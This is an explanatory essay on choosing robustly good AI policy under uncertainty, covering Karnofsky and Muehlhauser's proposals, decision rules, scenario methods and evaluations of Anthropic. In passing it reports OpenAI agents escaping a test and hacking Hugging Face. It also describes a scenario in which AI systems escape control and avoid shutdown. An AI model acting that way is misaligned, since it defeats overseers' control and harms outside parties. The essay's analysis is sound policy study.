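# Favoring robustly good AI policy actions under deep uncertainty

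## What did Karnofsky and Muehlhauser advise, and why?

Governments and philanthropic funders have to make decisions about artificial intelligence without knowing how the technology will develop. One rule of thumb is to prefer robustly good actions, those expected to help in most plausible futures and do little harm in the rest. The alternative is a bet, an action with a large gain in some futures and a loss in others. Speeding up one country's AI industry is a bet because it may help if the main danger is that a hostile government develops advanced AI first, but may do harm if the main danger is developing AI too quickly. Teaching officials how AI works looks useful in either case.

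The rule is meant for deep uncertainty, when people cannot agree on which futures are possible, how likely they are, or what an action would do in each. In AI policy, people disagree mostly about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition covers any kind of system with an effect that large, so a few narrow programs inside nuclear command systems would qualify if they caused a large nuclear war.

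Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser are the writers most closely associated with the rule. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and writes the blog Cold Takes. Muehlhauser led the funder's grantmaking on AI governance, which covers the laws, norms and institutions that affect how AI turns out for society. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to its newsletter (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

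Both men have had ties to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband to work on the company’s AI safety strategy*, reported that Karnofsky joined its staff in January 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, and he sat on the board of its rival OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He had disclosed in Cold Takes' *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century* (2023) that his wife owned equity in both companies. When Muehlhauser published his policy ideas in April 2023, he held an unpaid seat on Anthropic's board and owned no shares, and he disclosed this connection at the time. Anthropic announced in May 2024 that he was stepping down to focus on Open Philanthropy.

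### A funder's problem with goals

The reasoning behind the rule comes from a problem Muehlhauser faced as a grantmaker. He was looking for intermediate goals, which are more specific than "reduce AI risk" but broader than a single intervention. One example is licensing frontier models, the most capable models of their day. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Muehlhauser explained that he often could not tell whether reaching such a goal would do good or harm, which he called sign uncertainty. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, but it might also give the lead in AI to states with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics less zero-sum by raising growth, or it might leave too little time to make the technology safe.

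A funder can accept many grants that achieve nothing, but grants that may do damage lower a goal's expected value (the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability). Muehlhauser said that this was often enough for Open Philanthropy to drop a goal. Open Philanthropy funded training and career programs, advice for governments and companies, and research on how AI might develop and which goals deserved support. It also funded a few goals that he had come to think were good, such as better methods for establishing that an advanced AI system is safe.

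A year later, Muehlhauser (2021) was blunter in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field, and he reported "very little consensus" on which goals were even net-positive. The veterans did not agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk of catastrophe. He suspected that agreement had shrunk over the previous few years, perhaps because the field had more veterans and therefore more views.

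Muehlhauser therefore advised individuals to build skills and credibility over many years, so that they could hold useful positions during an "AI crunch time" when the decisions that matter most get made. He guessed that such a period, if it came before 2100, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. He said people could also help others enter the field, or do research that might settle which goals are worth pursuing. He was discouraging about such research because several people, himself included, had tried it for years, and he was not sure that the field understood its strategic situation much better as a result.

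Open Philanthropy then commissioned a more systematic attempt. In October and November 2022 Rethink Priorities, a think tank, asked 229 people with relevant knowledge how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, and 107 replied. The survey took place just before ChatGPT was released, and one of the people who ran it later said that events since then had created political opportunities that the list of goals did not reflect.

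### Caution, competition and the "robustly helpful" list

Karnofsky reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In a 2021 series of posts, he argued that transformative AI would probably arrive this century and put the chance of its arriving by 2036 at more than 10%. He was less sure what to do about it. His Cold Takes post *How to make the best of the most important century?* describes two ways of looking at the problem, which he calls frames.

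In the "caution" frame, the danger lies in how the transition happens. Karnofsky's worst outcome is misaligned AI, where AI systems pursue their own objectives at humanity's expense. The next worst is a scramble in which countries or coalitions with very advanced technology try to outrun or attack one another. Better outcomes require negotiation, and the best would give humanity time to reflect before it takes any irreversible step. Someone who thinks this way will want to build trust between the major powers and discourage governments and investors from pouring money into AI research.

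The "competition" frame focuses on who develops transformative AI first. The government or company that leads could make many of the decisions that follow, so it matters whether it is authoritarian and whether it understands the stakes. Someone who thinks this way will want more AI investment in less authoritarian countries and faster progress at laboratories whose leaders seem wise.

These recommendations conflict because people focused on caution want above all to avoid haste, while those focused on competition often want to move faster. The two groups also tend to disagree about whether foreign relations should be cooperative or adversarial. Karnofsky acknowledged that this contrast is simplified, since a cautious person might favor moving fast now so that one country gains a lead large enough to slow down later. He took both frames seriously but feared that people would overrate competition,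 partly because helping the good guys win is more exciting and more lucrative than preventing a disaster with no villain.

Much of the dispute depends on how hard it is to build advanced AI that does what its designers intend, known as the alignment problem. Rushing is reckless if alignment is very hard, but who leads matters more if it is easy. Karnofsky pointed to an informal survey of about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Some respondents saw less than a 5% chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future, others saw more than a 95% chance, and the rest were scattered in between.

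While that question stayed open, Cold Takes offered a list of "robustly helpful actions":

- technical research on alignment, such as training AI systems on human feedback, working out how they reason, and preventing their worst errors;
- research into the open strategic questions, including the difficulty of alignment and how soon transformative AI will come;
- helping governments and societies become "nicer", with more inclusive values and more thoughtful decision-makers;
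- spreading ideas and building communities, so that more people in AI companies and governments take the risks seriously and care about the whole world's long-run future.

He also mentioned donating, but warned that even $1 trillion sent to the right place would not let everyone relax. Karnofsky came closest to stating the rule outright in *Call to Vigilance*, the last post in the series. He advised readers to "take whatever robustly good actions you can today" and otherwise to get into a better position to act when the time comes.

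None of Karnofsky and Muehlhauser's recommendations is a regulation. They argue most carefully for alignment research, which could reduce the risk of misaligned AI or show how large that risk is. Knowing the size of the risk would be useful even to people who doubt that research can reduce it. The advice about nicer governments is nearly true by definition and gives legislators little to act on.

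### What governments should do, February 2023

Karnofsky wrote *How major governments can help with the most important century*, on Cold Takes, mainly with the United States in mind. He began by saying that most ways for a government to get involved in AI made him nervous.

Karnofsky gave three reasons. First, very little was known about what the key future situations would look like, so he preferred steps that have "limited downsides" and are useful across a wide variety of futures. This is the closest he comes to defining robustness. Second, he thought governments were "stickier" than companies, meaning they find it much harder to get rid of rules and processes that no longer make sense. Third, he thought governments at the time leaned too far toward the competition frame, so drawing their attention to AI might simply feed a race.

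The point about stickiness is an argument from option value, the benefit of being able to choose later, when more is known. It is also his most durable reason, because rules are likely to remain hard to repeal, while ignorance about the future should shrink as AI develops and a government's outlook can change with an election. He applied the same logic to companies in a companion post on Cold Takes. There he recommended that AI developers state in advance how they would handle dangerous situations, but not make these statements binding, because nobody can predict the future in enough detail to make sensible binding commitments.

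He first advised governments to avoid premature action, such as building up research into more capable AI. They should also educate their staff about the most serious risks and hire people who already understand them, because he saw few officials weighing caution and competition carefully. He advised voters to keep terrible people out of power.

He ranked intelligence on the state of AI in other countries highest among his concrete measures. A government needs to know if a rival is close to deploying a dangerous system, and also if no rival is close, because that knowledge could prevent a paranoid race. This measure fits the rule better than anything else on his list, since he can say how it would help in each of these two opposite futures.

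Karnofsky's Cold Takes post adds several measures that he considered "relatively low-downside". Agencies such as the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could fund alignment research; together they spend more than $10 billion a year. Governments could keep their options open for later monitoring and regulation, and get to know leading AI researchers and companies so that a future crisis goes more smoothly. They could also encourage investment in information security, since he thought governments were often better than companies at stopping determined thieves. He was even willing to see governments enforce strong security at key AI companies, which is much firmer than the rest of the post.

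Some months later, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, asked him whether he still advised holding off on writing AI regulation. He said that at a high level he did, though he now found some policies more attractive. His reason was that a company can change course, whereas a government has to set up an agency and issue directives, and then has trouble changing course.

### Twelve ideas, April 2023

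Two months after Karnofsky's post, Muehlhauser (2023) published a much more interventionist list, *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*. He started from a similar strategic picture and thought that the United States generally over-regulates. But he thought ambitious regulation was justified for AI because about half of the experts who answered one survey saw a reasonable chance of extremely bad outcomes, including human extinction.

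Several of the ideas would give the government control over advanced chips and models. It would require security features on cutting-edge chips, track those chips, and license large clusters of them. It would also restrict exports of frontier models and license their development. Muehlhauser suggested that the threshold for "frontier" might be the computing power that $1 billion could then buy.

Others would require AI developers to protect frontier models with stringent information security and submit them to safety testing, partly by an independent auditor. Developers would also have to report certain incidents, as airlines do, and the law would make clear when they are liable for concrete harms.

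A less restrictive group of proposals would support safety work. The government would fund research on alignment, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and model evaluation, and would also fund defensive information security. A narrow exemption from antitrust law would let rival developers cooperate on safety. The remaining proposal was a way to quickly shut down large computing clusters and training runs in an emergency.

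Muehlhauser described these ideas as guesses about what would reduce existential risk "in expectation", meaning on average across possible futures. He did not choose them for robustness, and an idea that reduces risk on average can still do serious harm in some futures if the gains in others are large enough. He warned that any of the twelve could turn out to be net-negative, even if his basic picture of the situation was right. He added that none had received enough scrutiny or was ready to put into law.

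Licensing and shutdown powers are bets, because they could help under some conditions and do harm under others. If frontier models are dangerous and regulators are competent, licensing lets the government see a hazardous project and stop it from spreading. If the danger is smaller than Muehlhauser feared, or if development moves to countries with lower standards, licensing sacrifices some innovation, whose benefits he thinks most people underrate. It would also be the kind of rule that Karnofsky expects governments to keep too long. A shutdown power could be very valuable in a crisis but dangerous if a government abused it. The mildest version, a manual power switch at a datacenter, is closer to a fire-safety measure, and Muehlhauser cites a datacenter fire in Strasbourg that the lack of such a switch made worse.

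His view of subsidies for American chip manufacturing and AI research, which he left out, illustrates sign uncertainty. He had weakly favored them a year earlier, but now weakly expected them to be net-negative because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner. He said that more analysis could change his mind back.

| Measure | Karnofsky, Cold Takes, February 2023 | Muehlhauser, April 2023 |
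|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Fund it through existing agencies | Fund carefully specified kinds |
| Information security | Encourage it, perhaps enforce it | Require it for frontier models and fund research |
| Expertise inside government | Train and hire knowledgeable staff | Not on the list |
| Intelligence on foreign AI | Top concrete suggestion | Not on the list |
| Independent safety testing | Not on the list | Require it for frontier models |
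| Licensing | Keep future regulation possible | License large clusters and frontier models |
| Emergency shutdown | Not on the list | Create the means |
| Public money for more capable AI | Avoid | Left out as probably net-negative |

Karnofsky and Muehlhauser both favor alignment research and information security, and both oppose funding faster progress. They disagree mainly about how a government keeps its options open. Karnofsky thought it should avoid committing itself. Muehlhauser thought that being able to slow AI during the most dangerous period mattered more than slowing it in 2023, and most of his twelve ideas would help create that ability. A government that has never tracked chips, for example, may have no way to slow AI when that period arrives.

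Open Philanthropy has since moved somewhat closer to Muehlhauser's list. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen recall that uncertainty led the funder to back academic research, new institutions and training, often for people who disagreed with one another. They still describe the uncertainty as substantial, but the work they now find valuable includes proposals, such as California's SB 53, to require large AI developers to follow safety and security practices.

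Karnofsky has become less sure that robustly good actions are easy to identify. In an interview recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he described how alignment research, the first item on his 2021 list, could backfire. It might crowd out an approach that would have worked, create a false sense of security, or help a malicious group control its AI. People are "prone to overestimate how robustly good our actions are", he said. He also called option value "kind of a bad concept" in policy, because giving a government the option to act is not neutral. That objection counts against his own 2023 advice to keep options open, and more strongly against the licenses and shutdown powers that Muehlhauser wanted in reserve.

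## When is an action that helps in most futures better than a larger bet?

In a footnote to his 2020 post, Muehlhauser gives a numerical example of sign uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether an action will help or harm. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of creating 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of achieving nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. If the grant instead has a 40% chance of creating the same benefit, a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, and a 40% chance of achieving nothing, its expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000.

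The second grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but it is worth half as much as the first. A harmless grant with a 20% chance of success would also be worth 20 units, so the risk of harm lowers the grant's value as much as halving its chance of success would. Whether to make the second grant depends on the funder's bar, the least benefit per dollar it will accept. At a bar of one unit per $40,000, for example, the first grant passes and the second fails. Muehlhauser said he met sign uncertainty more often in AI governance than in some of the funder's other work, such as grants for technical alignment research.

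Muehlhauser described this as "normal cost-benefit analysis". A loss of 100 units counts as much as a gain of 100, with no extra penalty for harm. If the second grant created 200 units when it succeeded, instead of 100, it would be worth 60 units and would beat the first grant despite the danger. Under this approach, a robustly good action is the better choice only when a larger bet's possible gains are too small or too unlikely to make up for its possible losses.

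### Failures that do nothing and failures that do harm

The same footnote connects sign uncertainty to hits-based giving, a strategy of accepting many failures to get a few very large successes. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that Open Philanthropy would support work more than 90% likely to fail if its expected value was high enough. He considered a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 premature deaths no better than a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. One of his historical examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution and saving over a billion people from starvation.

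Hits-based giving works best when failed grants do no harm. Ten grants with a 10% chance each of preventing 5,000 deaths would prevent 5,000 deaths on average, although about nine would fail. If each failure instead caused 556 deaths, the ten grants would do no good on average. Karnofsky compared hits-based giving to venture capital, but a venture investor can lose only the money invested, while a funder that helps pass a bad law can do harm far out of proportion to its grant. Karnofsky also noted that he had picked his historical examples for the size of their impact, whether or not it was positive, so they are weak evidence that a policy won't backfire.

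He advised grantmakers to consider a project's best and worst plausible results. In 2016 he used the worst case mainly to decide how cautiously to proceed and how hard to look for counterarguments. *Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving's current statement of the strategy, is stricter and recommends aiming for projects whose worst case is acceptable. It also gives a reason for even someone who cares only about expected value to be cautious. The funder suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, so a risky project that looks slightly better than a safe one may be worse.

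### An invented example

A government choosing between policies faces the same trade-off, usually without agreed probabilities. The scores below are invented. They assume that licensing frontier models prevents a disaster if dangerous AI arrives soon but otherwise sacrifices useful innovation, and that hiring expert staff helps a little in every future. The government can choose only one action.

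| Action | Dangerous AI soon | AI that is easy to make safe | Slow progress | Expected value at equal odds | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| License frontier models | +100 | −40 | −20 | 13.3 | −40 | 50 |
| Hire expert staff | +10 | +10 | +10 | 10 | +10 | 90 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If the three futures are equally likely, licensing has the highest expected value. Someone who wants the best worst case would hire staff, because its worst outcome is a gain of 10, compared with a loss of 40 under licensing.

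A third rule is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse an action does in a given future than the best available action. If dangerous AI arrives soon, a government that hired staff gets 10 points when it could have had 100, a regret of 90. If AI turns out to be easy to make safe, a government that chose licensing loses 40 points when it could have gained 10, a regret of 50. Licensing never leads to a regret above 50, so licensing is also the better choice under this rule.

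Whether licensing or hiring staff has the higher expected value depends on the odds of each future. Let *p* be the probability of dangerous AI soon, and suppose the other two futures are equally likely. Licensing is then worth 100*p* − 30(1 − *p*), which exceeds the 10 points from staff once *p* is more than about 31%. The experts in Karnofsky's informal survey disagreed widely about the odds of disastrous alignment failures. If each expert gave dangerous AI soon the same odds as those failures, the most optimistic would hire staff and the most pessimistic would choose licensing, even if they agreed on every score in the table.

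The size of the possible gain also matters. If licensing scored +1,000 in the first future, perhaps because it prevented human extinction, it would have the higher expected value once that future was about 4% likely. People who think the stakes are that high can therefore favor licensing even if they think the danger is unlikely.

Hiring staff is the robustly good action in this example, and licensing is a bet. But "robust" can refer to several rules, which do not always lead to the same choice. A government that wants to avoid the worst result will hire staff, while one that wants to limit its regret will choose licensing, and both could call their choice robust. *Robustness Metrics*, by McPhail, Maier and colleagues, cites published findings that different measures of robustness can rank options differently.

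A small change to a rule can reverse which action it favors. Analysts sometimes set a limit on regret and count the futures in which each action stays within it. With a limit of 20 points, staff pass in two futures and licensing in one. If the limit rises to 60, licensing passes in all three, while staff still pass in only two.

Regret also depends on which actions are on the list. Suppose the government adds subsidies for the AI industry, which score −100, +80 and +5 in the three futures. This raises the best available score in the second future from 10 to 80, so the largest regret from licensing becomes 120. The largest regret from staff is still 90. Adding subsidies therefore changes the better choice from licensing to staff, even though subsidies come last under all three rules.

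Hiring staff does better than doing nothing in all three futures, so doing nothing never beats it under these rules. Doing nothing loses on expected value, worst result and largest regret, and ties only when analysts count the futures in which regret stays within a limit of 20 or 60 points. Preferring robust actions therefore does not mean preferring inaction, at least when a useful and harmless action is available.

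Some proposals for AI strategy resemble the worst-case rule. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should give priority to avoiding a strategic disaster, whatever course artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They recommend making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They reject a strategy of winning the race to AGI, and they also do not want to restrict the pace of progress.

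### How analysts test a plan against many futures

Real decisions do not come with the scores filled in. The most developed method for working them out is robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, created for problems such as water supply and climate change. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast it with the usual practice of predicting the future and then choosing the best response. That practice can lead to gridlock if people argue over the prediction, or to overconfidence if they accept one that turns out to be wrong. RAND's method starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it fails:

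1. Decision-makers and analysts agree on the goals, the possible actions and the main uncertainties.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time, and record how the plan performs.
3. They use statistics to find the combinations of conditions under which the plan fails.
4. They look for changes that would fix those weaknesses, compare the costs and benefits, and repeat the process until the decision-makers settle on a plan.

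In 2005, for example, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in Southern California wrote a 25-year plan that relied on much more groundwater and recycled water but did not consider climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases, and in nearly 120 of them it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate, which the agency defined as failure. High costs occurred only when three things happened together: rain and snow decreased by at least 10%, less of the water soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imported supplies more than expected.

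RAND then tested a version in which the agency would compare supply with demand every five years and take further action if the gap grew too large. This alone cut failures to about 30 without changing the agency's first steps. The agency chose a version with more recycling and more water storage for dry years, which failed in 25 cases. Most of the improvement came from checking and adjusting the plan rather than from building more at the start.

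The method can also resolve sign uncertainty by finding the assumption that makes an action look good or bad. In 2007 Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal program that backed terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury expected the program to cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND varied 17 uncertain factors over thousands of runs. The two factors that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. With almost any other assumption about Congress, both agencies would have found that the program saved money.

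RAND's analysts ask what people would have to believe to reject one option and choose another. In the invented example, someone would have to believe that dangerous AI is more than 31% likely before licensing becomes the better choice. That figure is a threshold for choosing licensing, not an estimate of how likely dangerous AI is.

AI policy is a harder case because nobody has a reliable model of how a policy would affect the arrival of transformative AI. The number of possible futures also grows quickly as more uncertain factors are included. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI risk, reviewed several attempts to list these futures. An analysis of European competition law used five factors and produced 486 combinations, while another study used 14 and produced more than 15 million. Its researchers reduced these to four scenarios by asking experts which developments they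 expected, but this made the scenarios rely on forecasts, which they were supposed to avoid.

Studying each factor separately could save effort, but it might miss how the factors interact. For example, later arrival of AGI may seem safer, but earlier arrival could be safer if AI is easy to align and would bring large benefits. Convergence Analysis also expects most strategies to work in some scenarios and fail in others. Testing many futures therefore reduces the need for probabilities but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to judge which scenarios are more likely.

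In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) suggests a way to apply the method without a computer model. AI companies' safety policies already contain triggers, such as a rule that a model with a certain dangerous ability must have stronger safeguards, but these mostly concern one company's own models and one type of hazard at a time. Mengesha proposes a public registry of crisis scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The registry's staff could then find gaps and conflicts between the plans before a crisis, even if the participants disagreed about how likely the crisis was.

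### Writing out what happens next

A simpler test is to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better, as the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) recommends. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the people and governments involved would behave that way.

Some proposals have little content. Supporters of "democratic" AGI development, for example, may not be able to describe what anyone would actually do. A plan to beat China to AGI is incomplete unless it covers what the United States would do with its lead before China caught up. Retraining programs may rest on a bad analogy with earlier technologies, since AGI might also learn the jobs workers were retraining for. A treaty may depend on governments ignoring their own incentives to break it.

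The group found a problem in its own work this way. Its writers wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development, then realized that much of the technology needed to check compliance did not exist. So they added an urgent program to develop it earlier in the story and changed their policy priorities.

Scenario scrutiny can also show that a policy misses the main problem. In one scene from *AI 2027*, an American company doubts that its most advanced system is aligned, while a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Legal liability for AI developers, one of the measures on Muehlhauser's 2023 list, would do little to resolve that dilemma. The AI Futures Project accepts that liability might help if the main danger were criminals misusing AI, or as a small part of a larger package. It advises supporters of a measure like this to find a scenario in which it matters, then ask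 how likely that scenario is and how much they had to distort their expectations to reach it.

A good story helps fill in one column of the payoff table. It can show that a policy expected to score +100 would really score close to zero, but not how the policy would do in other futures or how likely any of them are. The group considers anchoring on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk of its method, because people tend to think an event is more likely once they have imagined it in detail. It therefore writes several scenarios and recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds. It regards a convincing story as necessary but not sufficient to show that a policy is good.

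### Britain's five futures

Officials who do not want to write their own scenarios can use published ones. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) offers British policymakers five scenarios that differ in how capable AI becomes, who can use it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it replaces and how well countries cooperate.

| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | Other main features |
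|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Security measures contain most harms, and job losses are limited |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Freely available models come close to the best ones, and attackers outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Allies agree on safety standards, and people stay involved in most work |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | AI is mostly safe but replaces many office workers, and much of the profit goes abroad |
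| Take-Off | Accelerates sharply | The United States and China race, and misaligned AI gains control of critical systems |

The scenarios assume that the British government does nothing new, so that officials can add a policy and consider what it would change. They show why the three futures in the invented example are too crude. AI progress slows in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but in Open Frontier some AI systems escape human control, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Licensing might prevent some of that harm, in which case its score of −20 for slow progress is too low. But it might achieve little, because Western regulation has little influence over the leading Chinese systems in that scenario.

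The Government Office for Science does not estimate how likely each scenario is, and it expects the real future to combine parts of several. Officials therefore cannot calculate a policy's expected value from the scenarios alone. Counting how many of the five scenarios a policy would improve is also a poor guide, because the result depends on which scenarios the office chose to include. The office added Augmented Growth to the 2026 set partly to balance the picture of risks and opportunities, and adding another fairly safe future will tend to make a policy designed to prevent disasters look less useful by this count.

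The same thing happens in the invented example if someone splits "slow progress" into two futures with identical scores and treats all four futures as equally likely. The expected value of licensing drops from 13.3 to 5, so hiring staff becomes the better choice, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

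## Do information security, evaluation capacity and government expertise help in most futures?

In the invented example, expert staff scored +10 in every future, but no real action is that safe. The usual candidates for robustly good AI policy are protecting models from theft, building the capacity to test them, and bringing people who understand AI into government. Karnofsky recommended security and expert staff to governments in 2023, and Muehlhauser wanted laws requiring security and testing. All three measures could backfire, and by late 2026 there was some evidence of how they work in practice.

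### Information security

Training a frontier model is very expensive, but a thief can copy the result, a set of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone with the weights can run the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. In 2024, RAND researchers defined five security levels by the attackers a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers a developer could probably stop |
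|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or do not single out the developer |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable states' hackers, in routine operations |
| 5 | The same hackers, when the theft is a top priority for their government |

Information security is useful in very different futures. If the main danger is misuse, security keeps dangerous models away from criminals. If the main danger is a race with a hostile government, it protects the leader's advantage. Some security controls would also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself onto outside computers. If AI progress slows, there is less to protect, but the unneeded security mostly wastes money and causes inconvenience.

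Nick Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a 2025 guest post for the AI Futures Project, was less sure about level 5. Marsh accepted that data centers this secure would greatly reduce the risk of theft, but argued that weak security provides some transparency because secrets leak. A developer that nobody can spy on could automate its research and pull far ahead before outsiders noticed. Strong security might also encourage racing, since a company has less reason to hurry to build a model it expects rivals to steal.

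Both objections are about keeping out governments. A company at level 3 can stop criminals and insiders, while foreign intelligence agencies can still learn roughly what they could before. It is hard to think of a future that goes better because a criminal gang has the weights, so level 3 looks robustly good. Level 5 is closer to a bet, because it helps if the main danger is a hostile state with a stolen model but may do harm if the main danger is a company developing AI in secret. A government could reduce that harm by requiring companies to report their progress as well as guard their weights.

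Marsh judged other policies by how they would work under four plans, which ranged from an international agreement to slow AI down to an unrestrained race between companies. Marsh called keeping a deal with China possible "perhaps the most robustly good" approach, and therefore favored a registry of advanced chips, which would help each country check that the other was not hiding computing power. Export controls on chips were harder to judge because they would deny China computing power if AGI came soon, but would also encourage smuggling, which makes an agreement harder to check, and push China to make its own chips. Marsh was more confident about tracking chips, which comes from Muehlhauser's interventionist list, than about the highest level of information security, even though information security comes from Karnofsky's cautious list.

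Guarding weights also delays the spread of AI capabilities less than it used to. Britain's AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Even if a company protected its weights perfectly, criminals could get similar abilities within a year from another developer's open-weight model.

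RAND's levels also barely cover attacks that start inside an AI company. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons letter to Britain's AI minister, committee chair Chi Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough after the incident. Preventing a repeat requires containing the AI system, which is a different task from protecting it against theft.

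### Evaluation

Testing models looks at least as safe a policy as guarding them. A good test warns people if a model is dangerous and can prevent a panic if it is harmless. Karnofsky made the same argument for gathering intelligence on foreign AI. The argument for testing assumes that testers can see what they need to and that someone will act on what they find.

The most revealing case is a review of an Anthropic risk report by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's risk reports cover how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, which could leave less time to notice and fix problems before much more capable models arrive. In May 2026, METR reviewed the February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The report relied partly on a survey about model use, which METR considered poor evidence of overall risk because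 of its sample size and framing, among other problems.

In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had greatly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. Anthropic was less certain in a confidential version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was a speed-up of just under 2x, and it called a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97x.

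By then METR was studying Anthropic from the inside. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work in which METR, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment. On November 5 it published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

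The main measurement was a combined benchmark score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

Despite the faster progress, METR agreed with Anthropic in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as concluding that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

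METR could not compel Anthropic to do anything, but it gave the public a better estimate than the company had. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is a reasonable concern for anyone worried about a race, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgment of evidence that METR itself said had several plausible interpretations.

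Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. Pip White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on December 4, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

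Evaluation can also give false assurance. METR based another review of the August report, this one about misalignment, entirely on Anthropic's own internal document. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. The company redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But if companies can block reviews, published reviews will tend to be favorable, and readers may mistake them for proof of safety.

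Better access would not solve every problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A model that passes nearly every test may be much more capable than its score suggests.

Government testers face similar limits. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the science ministry, and in a written exchange between Reed and Elmore (2026), in *USA*, the government said it continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment. But Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September. The institute evidently depends on developers' consent. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it as "treading a delicate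 path" while calls for regulation grow louder.

The American equivalent, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI), is in worse shape. Its director resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). By November it was "tiny", had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). In June, a House committee had advanced a bill to put the center into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), and other pending bills would give federal evaluators more power.

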